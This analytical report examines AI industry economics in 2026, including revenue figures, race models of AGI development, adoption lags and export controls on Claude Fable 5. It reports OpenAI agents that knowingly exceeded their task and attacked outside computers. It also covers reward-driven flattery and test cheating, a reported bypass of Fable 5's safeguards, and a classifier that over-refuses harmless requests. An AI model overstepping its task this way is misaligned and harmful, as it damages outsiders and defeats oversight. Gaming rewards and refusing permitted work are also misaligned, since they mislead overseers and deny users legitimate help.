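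The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI for July to September 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's come from unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| | Anthropic (company filing) | OpenAI (unnamed sources) |
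|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |

The companies have calculated revenue differently, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the $10 billion figure to remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at a public event, which would make it a company statement. Estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, are less settled. Blake reports a revision from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was unchanged over two months and that quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

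Spending runs far ahead of income at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, to about $18.8 billion, more than half its revenue. Its spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and hasn't had to publish such figures. In November it was spending roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue, which means its investors are paying mainly for future sales.

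The cycle can also slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140% to 47% and that the company went from an operating profit back to a loss. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes investors' growing nervousness about the amount of money going into AI. Anthropic warns that customers could spend less or switch to cheaper models.

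### Which came first in coding?

Incentives drove progress in coding only if the prospect of sales moved effort towards coding before the agents were good. Strong sales of good coding agents don't show this on their own, because the agents may have improved as a side effect of general progress, with the money following. In that case, incentives explain the industry's growth better than they explain its technology.

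| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI releases a model trained specially on public code |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code. Agents reliably finish coding tasks that take a person under ten minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Code passes $1 billion in annualised revenue |
| February 2026 | Claude Code reaches $2.5 billion. Agents reliably finish half-hour tasks |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's total annualised revenue reaches $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025 |

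The task lengths come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the Claude Code revenue from the investment site Inter Capital. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, mainly credits business adoption and Claude Code for the jump to $47 billion. It is unclear how much of the jump came from coding, because the last figure for Claude Code alone dates from February.

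A usable product clearly came before the large revenue. The change in training is harder to date because companies don't publish how they divide training compute among subjects. But when Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside the Claude Code preview in February 2025, it said it had focused less on competition problems in mathematics and programming, and more on tasks that reflect how businesses use models. So at least one company had adjusted its training to its customers by then, nine months before Claude Code reached $1 billion. Actual revenue from coding agents arrived too late to have caused this change, but expected revenue could have.

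Developers had other reasons to choose coding. Tests can check code automatically, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. Coding agents also help to build the next model, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Mathematics is a partial comparison, since computers can check many answers but few customers pay for proofs. The FrontierMath results showed that models improved enormously there as well. This suggests that ease of checking matters a great deal even without large sales, although mathematics also brings a company prestige and may improve a model's general reasoning.

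Money most clearly affected what rivals did next. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's coding tool, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that PYMNTS summarises. OpenAI then recovered with new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents that automate work, The Straits Times reports. By the third quarter, business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue, which Blake attributes partly to coding agents.

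Revenue also gives companies a reason to build scaffolds that barely improve test scores. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code over a plain loop. Yet PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, considers Claude Code better protection against competitors than a benchmark lead. It expects such a lead to lose half its value in six to twelve months. Customers have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, and replacing it would take work even if a rival's model were better.

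### More firms, more speed

Competition can affect safety as well as products. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. The prize for being first is very large, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. In the model, when more firms compete, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

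A much simpler game with invented formulas shows why. Suppose there are $n$ firms, and firm $i$ spends a share $x_i$ of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of being first is $x_i$ divided by the sum of all the shares. If firm $j$ is first, a catastrophe follows with probability $x_j$. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −1 to everyone. Firm $i$'s expected payoff is then

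$$U_i = \frac{x_i(1-x_i) - \sum_j x_j^2}{\sum_j x_j}$$

In equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own share. If we set the derivative of $U_i$ with respect to $x_i$ to zero and make all the shares equal, we get $x = (n-1)/(3n-1)$.

| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out while the others race as before |
|---|---|---|---|
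| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With more than three firms, every firm expects to lose from the race, but dropping out is worse. A firm that leaves can still suffer the catastrophe and can no longer win. The threshold of three comes from the invented payoffs, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number above which firms race even though AGI has negative expected value for them. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives the same reason for racing. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may also sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because such rules reduce the pressure to match a reckless rival.

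Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on compute could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one.

### When firms can respond to each other

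Firms in that model choose once and for all, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. A racing firm advances at speed 1, while safety research advances at a slower speed $g$. There is danger only when the leading firm is ahead of safety. Let profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$ when both firms race, and let the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) be a constant $\lambda$ whenever there is danger. If both firms start level with safety, they do better by both keeping pace with it than by both racing when

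$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

The right side is the profit growth they give up by pacing. If profits would grow 20% a year with racing and 10% with pacing, mutual restraint pays once the hazard exceeds 10% a year.

Restraint can fail even then, because each firm may still gain by getting ahead. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

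An experiment with human players fits the idea that people respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a player's own unsafe choice in the next. A higher maximum risk to the players themselves had no statistically significant effect in the same regressions. But the stakes in a laboratory game are much smaller than those a real company faces.

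Gan estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the research share that is best for all three together. If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the contest for first place accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the risk is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%. The rest arises because each company ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others.

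These percentages don't measure real competition. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of competition to produce that share. In Gan's model, halving the research share to 25% delays completion only from 18 months to 22, because compute keeps growing. The common rule is more drastic than it sounds, because by the same formula, delaying completion to 69 months requires cutting the research share to about 0.06%, which is close to stopping. If the formula is roughly right, modest changes in how companies divide their compute have little effect on the pace of AI.

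### Two states instead of many firms

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Their preprint, which hasn't been peer reviewed, comes mainly from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four quantities determine the outcome: the capability gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. There are four possible outcomes:

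- *Safe Harmony:* both states pause, because a catastrophe would cost too much.
- *Preemption:* both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- *Trust:* both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- *Subversion:* the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

A simplified calculation shows how the severity of a catastrophe affects a state's choice between racing and pausing. Suppose two equally strong states are in a winner-takes-all contest, where a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe $-C$. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, suppose it faces a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise always wins. Racing is then worth $0.85 - 0.15C$, which exceeds 0.5 if $C$ is below about 2.3. If the racing state had only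 an 80% chance of winning when no catastrophe occurred, the limit would fall to 1.2. Doubt about whether racing brings victory therefore makes a pause easier to sustain, as Roussel and colleagues also find.

This model gives a more hopeful result than the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, partly because its states can only race or pause. In the simple game with $n$ firms from the other model, no firm stops completely, however bad a catastrophe would be, because it can always race a little at little extra risk. A real moratorium would have to deal with that temptation, since a government could sign and still allow some secret research. The number of competitors also matters in the game with $n$ firms, while this model fixes it at two.

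Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about the people who would decide on a pause, because governments may care more about a rival's lead than voters do.

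### Is there a prize for coming first?

All these models assume that coming first brings a large reward. A critique on the legal site Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer what a leader discovers. AI products also show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. Recent sales support this, since within a year Anthropic overtook OpenAI and OpenAI's growth then recovered. But companies may race anyway if they believe the reward is large, and a system that speeds up its own development could create a more lasting lead than a coding product does.

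Competition can also slow a release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may launch too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or hold back to learn from a rival's experience. They also find that premature launches become more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

Customers also discipline developers to some extent, because they can abandon an agent that misbehaves. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express objects that customers' choices don't account for harm to outsiders. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked computers that belonged to neither OpenAI nor its customers. Courts can make a company pay for such harm afterwards, but that is little help against a catastrophe too large for any company or insurer to cover.

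### Direction as well as speed

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that incentives also determine the direction of progress, which race models usually treat as a single quantity. In his theory of directed technical change, inventors develop whichever technology they expect to be most profitable. Profitability depends on the price of what the technology helps produce and on how many people could use it. Both factors favor programming, because programmers are expensive and there are millions of them.

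Anthropic's plans extend this logic to other jobs. In its filing, the company estimates that knowledge workers contributed more than $40 trillion to the world economy in 2025, and it names finance, healthcare and manufacturing among its target industries. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company wants to move beyond answering questions and writing code to millions of agents working on assignments that last weeks. The expected market has shaped the goal before the product exists, as the incentive view requires. Anthropic also warns in the filing that the law is unclear on when an agent's actions bind the business using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up.

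Acemoglu thinks AI development is heading in a bad direction. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times), he argues that companies use reinforcement learning to maximise narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores, which can reward a model for flattering users or cheating on a test. Companies also retrain the whole general model for each new skill, so bad behaviour learned on one task may spread to others. He would prefer narrow applications, each with carefully chosen measures, and thinks the race for AGI is pushing companies away from these.

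He only suspects this, because nobody can see inside the models well enough to confirm it. His main example is the attack by OpenAI's agents, which noted that they were exceeding their task but continued because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. Their behaviour is consistent with training that rewards completion too strongly, but it doesn't show that the profit motive is responsible, because a publicly funded laboratory could choose equally poor measures. Narrow systems don't always work better, since Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialised systems on a simulated robotics test.

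A different objection is that researchers first discover what models can do, and investors then pay to expand what works. OpenAI's sales recovered in the third quarter as demand for its newer models rose, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion only after its annualised revenue had risen fivefold in five months.

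The objection is convincing about how coding agents began, but less so about what happened afterwards. Even when investors are responding to past capability, their investment can cause later progress. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments, for example, pay for compute that future models will use, so today's investment helps determine what those models will be able to do.

A funding cut caused by something unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates, would help separate the two effects. If agents kept improving at the same pace, investors would mostly have been following progress. If improvement slowed, or continued only in the products that still attracted money, that would support Acemoglu's account. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn of 2026 can't serve as this test, because customers may have held back because of the models themselves.

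## How far does the use of AI lag behind its capability?

By most measures, people and firms use AI far less than its capability allows, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as use. Leading systems have hundreds of millions of weekly users, but in July 2026 only about 22% of US firms reported using AI. Programmers have gone furthest in using it, but they release only about 30% more software while writing several times as much code. Part of the gap exists because habits and institutions change slowly, and part because agents are less dependable than their benchmark scores suggest.

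### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a standard account of how powerful technologies spread. With electricity, for example, scientists discovered the principles of electromagnetism (invention), engineers built electrical appliances (innovation), and households and factories gradually adopted them (diffusion). Slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide this process into four stages for AI, and give a way to measure each stage and reasons it can't go faster.

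| Stage | Example in software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Systems that can do a task but not dependably |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
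| Adaptation | Firms reorganise how they make software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan uses factories to explain why. In a steam-powered factory, gears and belts carried power from one large engine to every machine. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and kept everything else, which didn't work. The benefits came when they delivered power wherever it was needed and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws. Working that out took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course and thinks adaptation hasn't really started, even in software.

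Slow adoption could also slow the technology itself. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, discuss systems such as self-driving cars, which have to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. This limit is weaker where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming.

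The main practical claim of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. If so, employers, courts and regulators have many chances to shape the effects, and the speed of capability growth matters less. But in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, the essay's writers say that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on preparing society for attacks. Harm can also come before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test in the summer of 2026.

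### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the common feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies as a cognitive bias. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say this was a mistake and that they now think the feeling has a real cause. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers, faster connections and more websites, and they learned to use it as they waited. New AI capabilities reach users immediately, so users constantly have to decide whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing the wait made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still need time to change how they work.

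Their views have changed more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The guide described the field as nowhere close to it, although it acknowledged in a footnote that achieving it would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was asking what would follow if a company achieved it within a year, and he defended the framework as valid only "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He still expects no sudden effect on jobs. A system that designs better AI does not shorten the clinical trials for a new drug, for example, which often take 10 to 15 years.

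The guide also describes its core claim, that a long causal chain separates capability from impact, as very weak and almost tautological, so adoption data can hardly refute it. The data can test the stronger claim that adaptation takes decades, but generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years.

### Users, firms and working hours

The best-known adoption figures measure different things. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about whether they use AI. The consultancy McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026*, asks companies about agents and profits. Narayanan's slides estimate AI use among American adults and during their working hours, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a count of weekly users.

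| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of leading AI systems | At least 700 million | How long people use them, and for what |
| US adults who use generative AI | 40% | The same |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | How much each hour gains |
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | About 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 | How many employees use it |
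| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling agents (McKinsey) | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 | Whether the agents do the job well |
| Firms that report any effect of AI on profit (McKinsey) | 37% in both years | The size of the effect |

The slides convert the share of working hours that involve AI into a rise of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points in labour productivity. Both figures are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive. On that assumption, the gain depends almost entirely on hours of use. If AI were involved in 20% of working hours, the same calculation would give a gain of 5 percentage points without any improvement in the models. The slides date from 2025, before the surge in sales of coding agents, and the share of hours has probably risen since.

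The Census Bureau asked firms the same question at both dates, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. Four percentage points in eight months is six points a year, and at that rate half of US firms would use AI by early 2031. It could happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster after the early stages. But a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents write all its software. Half of firms could therefore count as users within five years while hardly any had reached the stage that Narayanan compares to rebuilding a factory.

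McKinsey's two results fit that distinction. Many more large companies are scaling agents than a year ago, but the share of firms reporting an effect on profit hasn't grown. Perhaps the agents don't yet save much money, or competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers. The guide suggests that in law and science, rivals use AI against each other, so everyone does more work to stay in the same position. For example, AI makes it easier to file a lawsuit, and each new suit needs lawyers on the other side. Profit is therefore a poor measure of AI use in a competitive industry, though most real gains should eventually show up in productivity across the economy.

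Surveys of a single profession can mislead too. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Some gaps between capability and use close very quickly. Few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until OpenAI added automatic model selection, after which their use rose dramatically. Most people had probably never wanted to choose a model. The barrier was a flaw in the product rather than slow human habit, so OpenAI could remove it without anyone having to learn or reorganise anything.

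*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares the two technologies in 16 European countries at the point when about a third of adults used each. The gap in use between people with high and low education, measured in percentage points, was typically about half as large for generative AI as it had been for the internet. Online banking also came after the internet but shows no such improvement, so later technologies don't automatically spread more evenly. However, Europeans were better educated in 2025 than in the mid-2000s, which affects the size of the gap at a given level of use. The comparison is evidence that AI had reached a broader public than the internet had at the same level of use, but it doesn't show that AI spread faster.

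### More code, but not as much more software

Software is the best place to look for fast effects, because agents are good at it and few regulations limit their use. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. (2026) found that they submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposals to change shared code) as at baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

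AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, cites similar findings from "Writing Code vs. Shipping Code". Among 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents led to eight times as many lines of code and 30% more releases. That paper is probably by Demirer and colleagues, so the two results shouldn't count as independent. Across all these figures, the effect shrinks as the measure gets closer to something a customer could use. Lines of code are also easy to inflate, since an agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 50. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so the number of releases could understate the gain.

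Narayanan and Kapoor explain the pattern with what they call a sandwich. Engineers *decide* what to build, *execute* it by writing and debugging code, and *deliver* it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up the middle part. If coding takes a share $c$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times faster, total output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

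Narayanan puts coding at about a third of the work. If agents made coding eight times faster, output would rise by 41%. Even if coding were instantaneous, output would rise by only 50%, because the other two-thirds of the work would take as long as before. The observed 30% would fit an eightfold speedup if coding took about 26% of the time. But a 2019 paper that the essay cites found estimates of this share from 9% to 61% in earlier studies. Instant coding would raise output by 10% at the lowest estimate and 156% at the highest.

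The formula suits a programmer who does every step alone. When different people write and review code, the slowest group limits how much the shop can release. Suppose the programmers at the shop with the password bug submit ten changes a week and their colleagues have time to review twelve. With a coding assistant, submissions rise to 21 a week, an increase close to the one that He and colleagues measured. The reviewers still approve at most twelve, so the shop releases 20% more and nine changes join the queue every week. The shop can hire more reviewers, let the queue grow or review less carefully.

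Agents' code may need more review than people's code. In SWE-chat, a set of logs from open-source developers that the essay also cites, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in what users finally saved. Changes made by "vibe coding", in which the user tells an agent what to do and doesn't check the code, introduced security holes at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. Requests to understand existing code were also more common than requests to write new code (19% against 13%), which supports the view that writing code was never the main obstacle. The developers chose to share their logs and may not be typical.

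AI as Normal Technology goes further and claims that better models won't shrink the first and last layers, because these depend on judgement and accountability. This claim is harder to accept in full. In the Bun project, both layers took little work, because the old program already settled what to build and its tests did much of the checking. If models become able to write good specifications and tests for new products, AI will shrink these layers as well as coding. A company might still require a person to approve each release, but only by choice or because of the law. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to make that choice, so their forecast of slow change is partly a recommendation.

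Employment figures suggest that AI has had a moderate effect so far. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the US was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they estimate it would have without AI. Their method misses people who left to work for themselves. Layoffs are a worse guide, because organisations can cut jobs based on what they expect AI to do. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% said their organisations had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% said they had made them because of AI already in use.

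### How much autonomy people give agents

One way to measure the lag is to compare how long people let agents work alone with the length of the tasks they could manage. The available figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures the agent's working time and the other measures how long a task would take a person. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs, which weren't typical, passed 45 minutes. Agents could reliably finish tasks that would take a person half an hour, but they often work much faster than people.

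Growing trust could explain why these runs lengthened smoothly across model releases, but so could users choosing larger tasks or setting up better tests.

Firms are often right to be cautious about using agents. An agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. It would then complete ten tasks in a row only 2.8% of the time, so someone would have to check all its work. AI as Normal Technology reports that none of the agent benchmarks Narayanan's team examined distinguishes between these two cases.

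His team therefore measured reliability separately, with 10 to 12 metrics in four groups:

- *Consistency:* whether the agent succeeds on the same task every time.
- *Robustness:* whether it still succeeds when its environment changes slightly.
- *Calibration:* whether it can tell from its own record that it did the task correctly.
- *Operational safety:* whether people can recover from its failures, unlike the deletion of a company's database.

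Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The exact size of the difference depends on which metrics the team chose and how it combined them. Still, the slow gain in reliability is a reason for slow adoption that doesn't depend on users being conservative. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision.

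Supervising agents takes time and energy. Willison, the programmer who found the Rust version of Bun on his computer, has said that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. An agent that needs constant attention may save little time even if it writes all the code.

Company demonstrations can make agents look more independent than they are. In May 2026, Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Five researchers, two of whom wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, pointed out that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. Google also didn't define what counted as human help, and it didn't release the code or the logs. The researchers still took the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

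Researchers could test directly whether users supervise agents out of habit or because the agents are unreliable. They could take real tasks from users who normally interrupt their agents, run the same agents on those tasks without interruption, and have the users judge the results blind. Habit would explain most of the gap if the unattended agents did as well as the supervised ones, but much worse results would show that the supervision was justified.

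### The case for faster diffusion

Some critics accept that change will be slow and object only to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers it more important to ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a future in which machines replace people in much of human endeavour, even if that takes decades.

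Other critics think diffusion is already fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart shows other services taking far longer. The guide argues that the comparison is unfair because Facebook, Instagram and Twitter become useful only once other people have joined, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription. Growth also slowed once the curious had tried ChatGPT, and a year later it apparently had about 200 million users. This reply works well against the chart, which covers only two months, but less well against the broader claim that diffusion is fast, because AI systems have since gained hundreds of millions of weekly users.

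Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than user counts, since firms don't usually keep paying for something they tried only out of curiosity. But much of Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 seems to have come from coding, so it shows fast adoption in one kind of work more than across the economy. Firms can also buy large amounts of AI long before they reorganise around it, so revenue can grow quickly while adaptation is slow.

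AI developers face fewer obstacles to using new models than most organizations do. They can use a model before its release, they employ people who know how to work with it, and they need no outside approval. Epoch AI looked for signs of this advantage among 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days on which these people contributed included more than 24 hours of work by this measure. The share was 2% a year earlier, although that figure is based on only two days, and about 1% in the second half of 2025.

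No one can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so either AI helped or the estimates are too high. The three estimates for a typical change varied widely, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were double the true figure, a 24-hour day would really be a 12-hour one, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. But a constant error wouldn't explain the rise over time. Epoch treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. The study also measures accepted code, so it doesn't show how much better Codex became. Still, these engineers can use the tool they are improving, which could speed up AI development while hospitals and law firms are still deciding what to buy.

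*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out the most ambitious reply, which is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the barriers to its own adoption. An AI system might study how a company works, adapt to it, connect itself to the company's software and learn on the job, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factory around themselves. On this view, today's productivity figures are a poor guide to what will happen once such systems exist. The opposing view is that regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes, and that organised opposition could delay it further.

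Each side is right about some barriers. A capable agent could write the software that links it to a hospital's records, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. But it could not make patients' bodies respond faster in a drug trial, and it could not accept legal liability unless the law changed. The number of barriers that a capable agent could not remove differs by industry, with few in software and many in medicine.

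The claim that present data are uninformative also makes the fast view hard to test in advance. But if better models solve their own deployment problems, as that view holds, the time firms take between buying an agent and using it routinely should fall with each generation of models. Researchers could start tracking that delay now across similar firms, beginning with jobs that need no regulator's permission. If the delay stayed the same while models improved, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion in a way that counts of users can't.

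## Have governments changed the pace?

Governments have several times delayed people's access to AI models. There is less evidence that they have slowed the development of better models, and most of it concerns Chinese companies that can't freely buy American chips. The US order against Claude Fable 5 made the model unavailable to everyone for 19 days, which is too short to show up in any measure of AI progress. The European Union's AI Act has so far led mainly to labels, paperwork and questions.

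Suppose a government acted against the model in the shop's coding assistant. *Delayed access* means the shop would lose the assistant for a while, or get it later than others, while the model's developer kept building the next version. *Delayed development* means the next version would come later. *Changed direction* means the developer would build something different, such as a model that refuses more questions about security or one that runs on other chips. A single order can have all three effects, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

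### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to all customers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, after researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both versions for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

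On 26 June the department let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on that version. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, ending a dispute that *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms worldwide on 1 July, and customers of the big cloud providers got it back soon afterwards.

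Customers probably lost less from the worldwide suspension than its scope suggests. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. The order didn't cover other companies' models or Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best general model.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic, which trained it, says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users who complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. For these users the order had a lasting effect on access, although Anthropic said it would try to reduce the false alarms. Not all of the refusals are due to the order, because even before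 the government acted, Anthropic had set its safeguards to block many harmless requests.

Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
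- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment could affect the pace most, because a developer that has to wait for outside tests may release later. But Anthropic hasn't promised to wait for approval, and it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

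OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also came out in stages. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a preview for the government as mandatory, but Mayer Brown quotes a developer's statement from 26 June that it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for this kind of cooperation, though a company may not feel free to refuse such a request just after a rival has lost its best product. Wider release followed in July, so the request delayed most customers' access by days or weeks.

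### Did Anthropic's development slow as well?

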